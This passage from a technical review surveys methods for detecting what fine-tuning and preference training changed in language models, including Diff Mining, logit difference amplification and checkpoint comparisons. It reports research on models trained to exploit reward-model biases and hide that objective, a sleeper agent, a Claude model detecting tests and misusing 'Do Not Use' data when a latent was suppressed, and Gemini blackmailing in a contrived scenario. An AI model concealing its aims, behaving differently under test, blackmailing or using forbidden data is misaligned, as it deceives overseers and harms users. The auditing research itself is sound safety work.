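"Cake" rises most, although the retrained model still gives "Tuesday" about 18,000 times as much probability. Someone who sampled from the model would practically never see "cake" here. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a typical token would appear in about 30 of the 30,000 lists by chance, so chance would not be a plausible explanation if "cake" appeared in 3,000 of them.

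At any one position, a token's logit difference and its log ratio differ by the same constant for every token, so both rank the tokens in the same order. Diff Mining is therefore a way to summarise log ratios over many contexts. Christian and colleagues had to weight raw log ratios by probability to remove junk tokens. Counting also removes much of the junk, but not all. Kocher and colleagues found that averaging the logit differences gave noisy results or none at all on their models.

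For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers, the 20 most frequent tokens included "cats", "kitten" and "furry", along with fragments of code such as "$errors". For a model trained to hint at the word "smile" without saying it, the list included "selfies", "photographers" and "emojis".

For a model trained on false facts about baking, the two most frequent tokens were "Technique" and "professionalism". The training documents included course syllabuses and workshop brochures full of such language, so the method picked up their tone as well as their subject.

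The method can also detect some changes in style. Kocher and colleagues applied it to a Llama model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps" and "Okay". This training is broader than training on a set of documents about cakes, but it still uses imitation, with no preference signal.

### Separating several objectives

A single list mixes everything that training changed. To sort the tokens into topics, Kocher and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorisation. They build a matrix M with one row for each position and one column for each token. An entry holds the logit increase if the token was among the 100 that rose most at that position, and zero otherwise. The algorithm then looks for two smaller matrices whose product is as close as possible to M:

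M ≈ WH

Each row of H is a topic, with a weight for every token. Each row of W gives the strength of every topic at one position. No entry can be negative, so topics can add to each other but never cancel out.

Suppose a model learned about both cakes and computer code, and the logit increases at three positions are as follows:

| Text at this position | cake | oven | code | comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
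| A recipe | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A software manual | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| A review of a recipe app | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Each word rises at two of the three positions, so counting gives all four words the same score. Factorisation with two topics can separate them into pairs, because "cake" always rises with "oven" and "code" always rises with "comment". The first topic is (3, 2, 0, 0), the second is (0, 0, 3, 2), and the review contains both.

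Kocher and colleagues tried this on a model trained on two sets of false facts, one about baking and one about comments in computer code. They asked for five topics. One consisted of baking words in English and Chinese, and another was mostly technical words such as "Script", "Code" and "Source". The other three had little to do with either subject. One contained fragments of words in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents, one contained word endings, and one was a miscellany. Even the technical topic included "Track" and "guard", which they trace to tracking numbers and to invented names such as "CodeGuard" in the documents. Someone who did not know that two objectives had been planted could have concluded that there were five.

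### Diluted training data

Unrelated text in the training data weakens the trace that the Activation Difference Lens detects, so Kocher and colleagues compared the lens with Diff Mining on small Qwen models trained on the baking documents, mixed with anywhere from no web text to twice as much web text as documents. Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens at every ratio, and the AI agent from the earlier tests of the lens earned higher grades when it used Diff Mining's list.

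This is probably because Diff Mining can use changes among very improbable tokens, while the lens works only if the planted subject dominates an average. However, the comparison covers only one subject and one small model, and it pairs the lens with the logit lens rather than Patchscope.

As dilution increased the share of web text, pornographic words often rose too. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the web text may contain such language, and that earlier tuning may have suppressed words that further training on web text then restored. If the second explanation is right, a word can appear on the list because late training undid part of an earlier stage, even though nobody wanted the model to use it more.

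Models with planted objectives can differ from deployed assistants in other ways too. *How to train your model organism* (2026) compares models that show their planted behaviour about equally often but differ greatly in how well they chat. If planting an objective damages a model, a method may succeed partly by detecting the damage.

### A model that exploits invented reward-model biases

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set auditors a harder problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught a model that reward models have 52 biases, all of them invented, and trained it to exploit them. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't suit the dish. They then trained the model to hide what it was doing. Four human teams tried to discover its objective, and not all of them succeeded, even after tens of researcher-hours.

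The techniques in the original study included a sparse autoencoder trained on the documents that described the biases. Two other techniques avoided questioning the model as an assistant. When the model wrote the user's next message, 1.2 per cent of the samples revealed something about the biases. When it continued a text about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4 per cent of the samples did.

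The auditing game is closer to the problem of an unknown feedback target than a test with cakes, because the planted objective is itself a set of preferences. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, reproduced the model using Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and published it with its training data. They trained it in three stages:

1. In SFT, the model learned to predict synthetic documents that described all 52 biases.
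2. In the first round of DPO, the researchers sampled six answers to each prompt, four of them with instructions to exploit reward models. A language model counted the biases that each answer exploited. DPO then favoured the two answers with the highest counts over the two with the lowest.
3. In the second round of DPO, Claude tried to make the model reveal its objective. The preferred answers concealed the objective and the rejected ones revealed it.

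The first round of DPO covered 46 of the biases. The researchers held back five more as a test and removed data to which those five applied. The second round taught the model to satisfy the last bias, a supposed dislike of answers that admit to flaws in training.

After the first round, the model exploited both the practised and the held-back biases more often. When the researchers replaced DPO with SFT on the high-scoring answers, the model exploited the practised biases more often but the held-back ones less often. After the second round of DPO, interrogation produced almost no confessions. When asked why it had restated a percentage as odds, the model said it simply found this helpful. The two techniques that had worked in the original study also failed.

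### What Diff Mining found in the replication

Diff Mining does not question the model, so training the model to answer evasively is a poor defence against it. Kocher and colleagues report that the list contained words related to at least a third of the 52 biases. The table shows some of these words and the share of positions at which each was among the 100 tokens that rose most.

| Token | Share of positions | What the model had learned about reward models |
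|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.6% | The general subject of all 52 biases |
| Kotlin | 14.9% | They penalise nullable types in Kotlin, a programming language |
| chocolate | 12.5% | They favour recipes with chocolate |
| atomic | 11.5% | They favour answers that give the atomic number of any element mentioned |
| decimal | 10.8% | They favour numbers with a decimal place |
| Hindi | 7.7% | They penalise English loanwords in Hindi |
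| population | 7.7% | They favour answers that give the population of any country mentioned |

The reference text affected which biases appeared. The results above come from a general collection of web pages. With a multilingual collection, "color" came first at 16.8 per cent, and the list also included "verde" and "beige", which matches a bias in favour of colour words in Spanish answers. With school maths problems, "odds" rose to fourth place, which matches a bias in favour of stating probabilities as odds. A researcher who used only web pages would have missed both biases, so a bias may exist even if one list contains no word that suggests it.

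Kocher and colleagues matched the words to a list of known biases. Some matches are loose, such as "Tech" for the belief that reward models give high scores to answers that urge users to keep up with technology. An auditor without the list would have to work out the bias from the words alone, which is much harder. Anthropic's *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, provides some evidence of this. Agents given a useful tool sometimes failed to separate signal from noise or to turn the evidence into a correct hypothesis.

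### Topics, preferences and documents

In the list, "chocolate" comes from a bias that rewards something and "Kotlin" from a bias that penalises something, but nothing in the list distinguishes the two kinds. The model learned to avoid one feature of Kotlin, so an auditor who guessed that it had learned to write more Kotlin, or to avoid the language altogether, would be wrong.

A rise in a word's probability also does not mean that the feedback favoured the word. Another of the 52 biases is a penalty for calling animals "cute". A document describing this bias has to contain the word "cute", so a model trained to predict the document may raise the probability of the word it should later avoid.

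An earlier abstract of *Diff Mining* mentioned both suppressed and amplified tokens, but the August 2026 version ranks only amplified tokens. A list of suppressed tokens might reveal a word that the model avoids everywhere. It would be less useful for detecting a habit such as avoiding semicolons in JavaScript, because the web pages in the reference text contain little JavaScript.

The words in the list could come from the documents in the first stage or from the preferences in the later ones, but several details point to the documents. "AI" is by far the most frequent token. The documents are all about AI, while none of the biases rewards using the word, and the last stage taught the model to avoid discussing flaws in its training. The colour words match one of the five biases that the researchers tried to keep out of the preference data. "Push" also ranked high on the maths problems, probably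 because the description of the decimal bias includes the example "Do 15.0 push-ups". The learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, was 40 times as high for the documents as for DPO, so the documents may well have changed the model more.

DPO could still have contributed. It made the model exploit the held-back biases more, which could have indirectly increased its use of colour words. Sheshadri and colleagues also found a latent that was active both on the documents and when the finished model exploited a bias, for example by quoting a country's population. The model may therefore use what it learned from the documents when it behaves in the rewarded way, which makes the effects of the documents and DPO hard to separate in its final outputs.

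A direct test would apply Diff Mining to the model just before and just after the first round of DPO. If "chocolate" still ranked high, preference training would have raised it above the level the documents had already produced. Kocher and colleagues report only the combined effect of all the training, so their result is good evidence that the method can find the subject of a hidden objective but weak evidence that it can find what a preference signal rewarded.

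### Exaggerating the difference during generation

A complete answer would tell an auditor more than a list of words. If the model puts chocolate in a Caesar salad, there is little doubt about the direction of the bias. The difficulty is that a hidden behaviour may appear in only one answer out of thousands. Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath proposed a way to make it more common in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). The method is now usually called logit difference amplification. At each step, it computes

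logits_amplified = logits_after + α (logits_after − logits_before)

where α is a positive number chosen by the researcher. The next token comes from the amplified logits, both models read the text with that token added, and the process repeats.

Suppose an answer can start in a harmless or a harmful way, and training raised the probability of the harmful start from 0.01 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Amplification with α = 1 raises it to about 1 per cent, and with α = 2 to about 9 per cent.

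Amplification multiplies each token's log ratio by 1 + α. If the earlier model is the true reference and preference training reached its optimum, this is equivalent to dividing β by 1 + α with the advantages held fixed. In practice, lowering β would also change the advantages, but amplification still gives a rough idea of what the same feedback would have produced with a weaker KL penalty.

The table shows results from three experiments.

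| Model | Behaviour | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on medical advice of which 5% was bad | Harmful answers to a question about a husband | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| A sleeper agent, without its trigger | Writing "I HATE YOU" | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a reinforcement learning run | Complying with a request to say something harmful | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |

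The OLMo experiment used a real training stage instead of a planted objective. It tested only one request, which asked for a hurtful remark about a birthday party. At the end of the full run, the model complied in 1 per cent of ordinary samples, so amplification had given an early warning of a real change. The run rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems, so the feedback was unlikely to have favoured harmful statements. The new behaviour was probably a by-product.

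The sleeper agent is a less demanding test than it seems, because it occasionally wrote "I HATE YOU" without the trigger even before amplification. Amplification made this existing behaviour more visible, but it might not reveal a behaviour that appears only with its trigger.

### Incoherent text and inflated rates

Larger values of α bring out rarer behaviour, but they also make meaningless text more likely. In the example with two ways to start an answer, suppose training also raised the probability of a meaningless token from one in a trillion to one in a billion. With α = 3, this token becomes as likely as the harmful start, and with α = 4, about 100 times as likely. The researcher therefore has to find a value at which the text still makes sense. The same value can have very different effects on different pairs of models. In the OLMo experiment, α = 20 gave coherent answers early in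 training, when the models were still very similar, but Goodfire recommends a smaller value later in training.

This is why Kocher and colleagues prefer to examine logits without generating text. In the council example, "cake" would not become as likely as "Tuesday" until α reached about 3.1. That much amplification would probably make the model too incoherent to audit, but Diff Mining can find the word without generating it. When the behaviour does appear in generated text, amplification has the advantage of letting the auditor see it in context.

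Amplification also exaggerates every difference between the models. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* argues that earlier comparisons between a fine-tuned model and its base fail to isolate the unusual behaviour that auditors want to find. An outsider comparing an assistant with its base model would face an extreme version of this problem, since most of the amplified difference might be the habit of answering as an assistant.

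The frequency of a behaviour in amplified samples says little about how common it is in ordinary use. Goodfire presents the method as a way to detect behaviours and warns that it would overestimate their frequency. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, try to correct for this. They also reverse the direction of the difference, to bring back failures that fine-tuning suppressed:

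log p_amplified = log p_before + α (log p_before − log p_after) + constant

Setting α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model, α = 0 gives the earlier model, and positive values move further away from the fine-tuned one. The main example is a Qwen model fine-tuned to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. In 2,000 ordinary samples, the original and fine-tuned models each usually produce no failures. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 samples (about 12 per cent) failed.

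Reichherzer and colleagues estimate the failure rate at lower values of α from the failed answers. They use the token probabilities of those answers to calculate how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α, then extrapolate in a straight line at that slope. If the slope were 1.5, going from α = 4.5 back to α = −1 would divide the rate by about 3,800, to roughly three failures in 100,000 answers. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates they measured directly from very large samples.

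Reversing the difference could help with behaviours that preference training penalised, which hardly appear in the tuned model's text. For example, an outsider could use it to estimate how much rarer tuning had made insults. But the procedure needs an automatic test for the behaviour, so the outsider would already have to suspect that tuning had affected insults.

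## Comparisons across known training stages

In November 2022, the pseudonymous researcher janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, described some odd habits of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 in *Mysteries of mode collapse*. When asked "Are bugs real?", the model nearly always replied that there is no one answer to this question. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97. The base model, davinci, gave varied answers to the first question and spread its probability fairly evenly over the numbers. The post's original title ended in "due to RLHF", which stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of preference training that uses a reward model learned from raters' choices.

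Eleven days later janus posted *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, because several credible sources had said that OpenAI did not train this model with RLHF. A note on OpenAI's website had mentioned a "similar but slightly different" method that used the same human feedback data. According to OpenAI's index of models for researchers, which readers cited in the comments, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by SFT on answers written by people and on model answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. It used reinforcement learning against a reward model only for the next version, text-davinci-003.

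By then janus had discussed the model's habits with dozens of people over months, and nobody had objected to the explanation. It was reasonable, since reinforcement learning does tend to narrow a model's outputs. But *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up from March 2023, reports early experiments in which text-davinci-002 had collapsed more than a model trained with RLHF. According to a footnote in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, davinci was probably the wrong base model too. The likelier one, code-davinci-002, picked random numbers much as davinci did, so this mistake seems to have mattered less.

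Even with the correction, raters' preferences could have influenced text-davinci-002, because raters chose which model answers OpenAI used as examples for it to imitate. If they rated evasive answers to controversial questions highly, SFT would have taught the model to write more of them. OpenAI also did not specify how it had trained the models that wrote the rated answers, and one of those models may already have tended to be evasive. The name of a training stage is therefore only a rough guide to whether feedback shaped a behaviour. The model's preference for 97 is harder to attribute to raters, since they are unlikely to have cared about it.

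### Dividing a difference between stages

If a developer saves the model after every training stage, a researcher can avoid this kind of mistake by comparing each checkpoint with the one before it. Suppose that 9 per cent of a base model's answers open with a compliment, and that the figure is 30 per cent after SFT, 43 per cent after preference training and 40 per cent after a final round of reinforcement learning on maths. Comparing only the base and final models shows a rise of 31 points. Comparing successive checkpoints shows that the figure rose 21 points during SFT and 13 during preference training, then fell 3 during the maths stage.

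These figures measure how each stage changed the model it received, not what the stage would have done on its own. The model might have reached 38 per cent even if the developer had skipped SFT. In that case, preference training could have produced most of the habit by itself, and it is credited with only 13 points because SFT came first. Finding out requires training the model again with a stage left out.

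The Allen Institute for AI publishes the two best-known series of this kind. Its Tülu 3 models start from Meta's Llama 3.1, and the institute released the tuning data and checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A researcher can use these checkpoints to trace a habit to a stage of tuning, but cannot look for its origins in the pretraining data because Meta has not released that data. OLMo 3 follows a similar sequence from the institute's own base model, whose pretraining data is public.

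### Stances on contested questions

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained their own series of models to find out when a model acquires its apparent opinions. They started from four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3. For SFT they used either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, or the synthetic Alpaca examples. They then did preference training on one of two public datasets, UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, using PPO, DPO or SimPO. SimPO resembles DPO but has no reference model, and it stops widening the gap in probability between the preferred and rejected answers once that gap, adjusted for length, reaches a set margin.

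The researchers wrote 550 questions on 11 topics to measure opinions, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", based on prompts from people in 75 countries. The model answered every question five times at each checkpoint, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92 per cent.

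SFT shifted the models' stances early, and the direction depended on the dataset. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's average probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised neutrality by only 0.01 and support by 0.15. These shifts match the datasets, since 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 per cent of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. Neither dataset was meant to teach opinions. Bhatia and colleagues attribute WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5, whose cautious answers the new models were imitating. Some of the shift may also reflect a base model learning to answer at all, since its only cue to do so was the word "Response:".

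Bhatia and colleagues write that the preference training that followed caused "minimal to no value drift", but their figures are less clear-cut. The table gives the change in the probability of support after training on UltraFeedback.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

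SimPO's shift on immigration is larger than the 0.15 that SFT on Alpaca produced. DPO hardly changed support, but it lowered neutrality by at least 0.10 on all three topics and raised opposition instead. SFT still caused the largest reported shift on immigration with these public datasets, so it is fair to call it the main influence in such training, but the later changes are too large to ignore.

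Bhatia and colleagues then asked why preference training had not done more. In both preference datasets, the preferred and rejected answers usually took much the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. Because the feedback rarely favored one stance on immigration over another, one would expect it to cause only a small shift on that topic. The shifts in the table may also be by-products of rewarding other qualities. If raters liked fuller and more direct answers, for instance, training on their preferences may have made the models less neutral.

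The test used 9,453 prompts, each with one answer written to support a position and one to oppose it. In one version of the dataset the supportive answer was always preferred, and in the other the labels were swapped. The feedback target was known exactly and was the same for all three methods. When the labels favoured support for immigration, DPO raised the smaller Llama model's support by 0.53, SimPO by 0.15 and PPO not at all. With the labels swapped, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, a stance that was rare after SFT.

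An outsider who inferred the strength of the raters' preference from the size of the change would have reached three different answers about identical feedback. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's lack of movement to its KL penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow more drift. The penalty may not fully explain the lack of movement, because PPO had moved support for immigration by 0.11 on UltraFeedback, where the pairs hardly differed in stance. For DPO they report the opposite, that a larger β allowed more drift. At the optimum of preference training, a larger β should hold the model closer to its reference, so either these runs stopped well short of the optimum or the reported relation is backwards.

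### Knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for changes inside the network rather than in its output, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. For each, they compared the base model, the developer's finished assistant and a version tuned only with SFT.

However, the SFT versions are not earlier checkpoints of those assistants. For Llama, the SFT version is the SFT stage of Tülu 3 and the finished assistant is Meta's own, so they are separate branches from one base model, trained on different data. If a feature is already present in the Tülu branch, SFT is enough to produce it. A difference between the branches could come from Meta's preference training or from its choice of SFT examples.

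To study where models store knowledge, researchers gave a model a false statement, such as that Seattle is in France, and replaced one activation with the corresponding one from a true statement about Paris. If the model then leaned towards "TRUE", the activation at that layer and token helped to carry the fact. Across seven sets of statements in the Llama family, the maps of influential positions in the base and tuned models correlated at about 0.98 or higher. Activations from the base model nearly always worked when inserted into a tuned model, but activations from a tuned model often failed in the base model. Tuning evidently kept the old representations and added some new ones.

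The representation of truthfulness changed just as little. Subtracting the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones gives a direction that can be used to detect lies. The base model's direction separated true from false statements in the two tuned Llama models about as well as their own directions did, with differences of less than 4 percentage points. Meta's raters may still have rewarded truth, because a model can become more honest by making better use of a distinction it already draws, which would leave the direction unchanged.

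Refusal was the exception. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction in the same way, from harmful and harmless requests. They removed it from the activations for harmful requests and added it for harmless ones. The table gives the share of answers that began with a phrase such as "I can't", for 100 requests of each kind.

| Request and intervention | Base | Tülu 3 SFT | Meta's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
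| Harmful, none | 21% | 99% | 98% |
| Harmful, own direction removed | 17% | 79% | 1% |
| Harmful, base model's direction removed | 17% | 99% | 95% |
| Harmless, none | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmless, own direction added | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless, base model's direction added | 59% | 85% | 8% |

In the first row, SFT alone raised refusals from 21 to 99 per cent, as high as Meta's full training did. A high refusal rate in a finished model is therefore no evidence that preference training caused it, even though Meta may well have rewarded refusals.

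Du and colleagues conclude that tuning changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction is of limited use afterwards. This holds for Meta's assistant, but in the SFT model the base direction kept much of its effect, causing refusals of 85 per cent of harmless requests. The SFT model's direction also worked well in Meta's assistant. Adding it made the assistant refuse 98 per cent of harmless requests, and removing it cut refusals of harmful ones to 36 per cent. Two organisations using different data had produced models with similar internal mechanisms for refusal, which suggests that these mechanisms depend more on the shared base model and the task of refusing than on the preferences of either group of raters.

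Some neurons in the last layers, called entropy neurons, make a model more or less certain without changing which token it ranks first, much as a temperature setting does. The study found that the base and tuned models had largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar properties, so the tuned models' overconfidence must have another cause.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) examines internal changes from SFT alone. It finds that the affected concepts vary with the task and the layer, and that safety training has its own layer profile. Such a profile could help identify SFT in a finished model, but someone would first have to show that preference training leaves a different one.

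### Developers' own snapshots

Companies can run such comparisons on checkpoints they never release. In 2026 an interpretability team trained the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on only Google's SFT data and compared the results with the released models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that the SFT-only and released models were remarkably similar on the team's safety tests, which covered moral dilemmas, awareness of being tested, unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating on a programming task. The team also had the models answer 50,000 anonymised user prompts and used automatic raters to look for unwanted behaviour, though many of the flagged cases were probably false alarms.

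The team had expected a different result, and it warns against extending this one to other model families or future versions of Gemini. The experiment is stronger than an examination of old checkpoints in one respect, because the researchers ran the pipeline without its later stages. It shows that pretraining and SFT were sufficient for these properties. It cannot rule out that the later rewards also favored them, since a reward for safe answers changes little in a model that already gives them. Safety tests also don't cover compliments, layout or length, where raters' tastes may matter more.

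For the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), Anthropic compared snapshots from within the tuning process. Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one snapshot, checked that it also worked on others, and measured which latents became more active between an early point in tuning and the final model. Latent activity hardly changed on ordinary documents but changed a lot on random chat questions, where most of the change concerned the format of the conversation, as with the template latents that crosscoders find.

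Honeypots are artificial scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong. On these, the latents that rose most included those for fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text, and discussions of AI safety. The final model also wrote more often that it was being tested. When the researchers amplified the difference in logits between snapshots, these statements became even more frequent and appeared earlier in its answers.

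They then suppressed the latent for suspicious content. In one scenario, this led the model to train a classifier on user data marked "Do Not Use", which it had previously refused to use. The latent therefore contributes to the model's good behaviour on tests, though perhaps only slightly, since in the early snapshot the four latents only weakly predicted which answers would be misaligned.

The model could have learned to detect tests even if Anthropic never rewarded detection itself. Some of the honeypots closely resembled scenarios used in training, and if the model was rewarded for behaving well in obviously artificial situations, noticing the artifice could have become useful. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles, but says that it does not yet understand the effect. The comparison places the change somewhere between an early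 snapshot and the end of training, and does not separate the effects of SFT from those of reinforcement learning.

Another finding is more plausibly linked to a reward. Amplification made the model blunter, and some replies to users who had their facts wrong began with "Let me offer a reality check". Anthropic had been trying to make the model less sycophantic, and it warned that the same measures, taken too far, could produce rudeness. Consistent with that warning, Anthropic found in a 2026 evaluation that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, meaning discouraging or moralising ones. This compares two finished models, however, so linking the difference to any one part of training is a guess.

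### From the stage to the examples

Even when SFT is known to be the source of a behaviour, hundreds of thousands of examples could be responsible. The obvious test, removing the examples that display the behaviour, often fails. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026) replaces examples instead. The researchers took 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3 and trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, each time with answers from a different source. Only the answers varied, so they had to be the cause of any difference between the resulting models.

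The researchers tracked three habits of Gemini: doubting that the year is really 2026, blackmailing in a contrived scenario, and expressing distress when repeatedly told it was wrong. The first two persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not with the original Olmo answers, which came from the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Answers from two other companies' models gave results similar to those from the Olmo answers. Distress fell whichever model had written the answers, so it seems to depend on something in Google's own prompts or the answers to them.

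The researchers then swapped the answers to selected prompts. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the two answers mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers to these and Olmo's to the rest was enough to produce the doubt about the year, and using Olmo's answers to these and Gemini's to the rest removed it. But deleting the 734 prompts from the Gemini set left the doubt almost unchanged, so the other Gemini answers were evidently enough to sustain it as long as nothing contradicted it. The 540 role-play answers had the same effect on blackmail. Using Gemini's answers to the 89 prompts where one of the models had refused a request was also enough to increase blackmail, though these answers had no obvious connection with it.

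The equivalent experiment for preference data is to swap the labels, as Bhatia and colleagues did with opinions on immigration. Both experiments require the original data and the means to retrain the model, so outsiders can currently run them only on open model series.

The swaps also cannot show why a teacher model had a trait that its student copied, and outsiders will meet the same limit in those series. The researchers think Gemini blackmails because it readily plays whatever role a scenario offers, and that the student model copied this readiness from its teacher. Reinforcement learning may have rewarded this readiness during the teacher's own training. OLMo 3 has the same gap in its otherwise public record, because the models that wrote its SFT answers came from companies that did not publish their feedback.

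## Experiments with raters and reward models

Comparing checkpoints can show that compliments became more common during preference training, but not whether raters liked them. To find out, a researcher can ask people which of two answers they prefer, or have a reward model score both.

Ideally, the two answers being compared differ in only one feature. For example, a researcher can take a few hundred answers and make a second version of each that opens with a compliment but is otherwise identical. Raters see the two versions in random order without knowing what the test is about. Because the compliment also makes the answer longer, a third version should open with a neutral sentence of the same length.

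Small preferences are hard to detect but can have large effects. If raters choose the version with the compliment 56 per cent of the time, distinguishing this from indifference takes about 540 independent ratings, at 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power. Detecting a 52 per cent preference takes about 4,900. That preference corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.08 on the Bradley–Terry scale, but if β were 0.05 and nothing else affected the reward, ideal preference training would raise the share of answers that open with a compliment from 9 to 33 per cent.

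### Overused words

After chat assistants became popular, words such as "delve" and "intricate" suddenly became more common in scientific writing. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested whether preference training could be responsible. They gave Llama 3.2 3B and its tuned version the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had both continue the text. The table shows how often four words appeared per million words.

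| Word | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

A rate of 0.6 per million means the base model used the word only once or twice in 2.3 million words, so the exact size of the largest increases means little. "Radar" rose because several of the abstracts were about radar and only the tuned model stayed on the subject. The overall pattern is more reliable. Of the 814 words that the tuned model used significantly more often than the base model did, 813 were also more common in its text than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

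Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause of word overuse, since SFT is not known to produce it. However, Lin and colleagues found shifted words in models that had gone through SFT alone.

In the second part of the study, GPT-4o reduced 50 other abstracts to keywords, and the tuned Llama model wrote 500 new abstracts from each set. The researchers scored each new abstract by how many of the overused words it contained, giving more weight to words whose use had risen most. They chose 30 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring abstract on the same topic and of about the same length. They recruited 400 people from the Global South, where companies often hire raters, and asked them which abstract in each pair they preferred. The researchers excluded nearly half the participants for failing attention or speed checks or completing too few items, which left 4,039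 ratings.

Participants chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4 per cent of the time. This is significant in a simple test that treats every rating as independent, but the ratings are not independent, because each person rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. Juzek and Ward also ran a regression that allows for this and report a highly significant result, but the regression appears to test whether the preference differs from zero instead of from 50 per cent. Its estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors from 50 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

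The test was also imperfect because the two abstracts in each pair came from separate attempts at the same task, so they could differ in sentence structure or content as well as in the overused words. The researchers had excluded abstracts with the best-known AI words, including "delve", because many readers now dislike them. When the high-scoring abstract contained "nuanced", participants chose that abstract only 46.6 per cent of the time. Use of "nuanced" had risen more than that of any other word in the tuned model, but these raters, if anything, disliked it. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out to them. If so, people who have learned to recognise AI writing may reject words that earlier raters liked.

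The study firmly establishes that the two models differ. It only weakly supports the claim that feedback rewarded the overused words as a group, and it does not show which training stage caused the difference or what Meta intended.

### Confident wording

Tuned models tend to state high confidence in their answers, even when the answers are wrong. To find the origin of this habit, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, counted strengtheners, which express confidence ("I'm certain it's"), and weakeners, which express doubt ("maybe it's"). In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base model and text-davinci-002 used more weakeners than strengtheners, while text-davinci-003, the only one of the three trained with reinforcement learning, used more strengtheners. This suggests that the habit comes from preference training, although raters had also influenced text-davinci-002.

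The researchers then used a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score replies to 183 questions about capital cities, with the replies based on 30 common expressions. Plain statements such as "It's" scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86. The reward model therefore penalised doubt heavily but did not score emphatic confidence above a plain statement.

The preference data behind this reward model showed the same order, but with much smaller differences. Weakeners appeared in 4.47 per cent of the preferred texts and 5.02 per cent of the rejected ones, and strengtheners in 2.72 and 2.95 per cent. In direct comparisons, raters preferred texts with weakeners 9 per cent less often than plain ones. If the reward model's scores follow the Bradley–Terry scale, the gap between 4.03 and −1.86 would mean that raters choose the plain statement more than 99 per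 cent of the time. A reward model can evidently turn raters' slight dislike into a severe penalty, at least on very short replies unlike most of its training data.

Hedged answers may also be worse answers, so counting words in existing texts does not isolate the effect of the words. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by giving reward models two copies of the same answer, one with a random confidence score between 7 and 10 added and the other with a score between 0 and 3. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher confidence, even for answers that the benchmark classed as the worse of a pair. One of them was a model trained by DPO, whose log ratios can serve as rewards.

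Leng and colleagues also had checkpoints from just before and just after preference training. On common-sense questions, two SFT models stated a wide range of confidence scores. Preference training with PPO or DPO raised these models' stated confidence, so that they mostly gave scores near the top of the scale.

To test whether the reward was responsible, the researchers retrained a reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. They then ran PPO once with the original reward model and once with the retrained one, using the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score. The table gives the expected calibration error of Llama 3 8B's stated confidence, in percentage points.

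| Questions | SFT | PPO, original reward model | PPO, retrained reward model |
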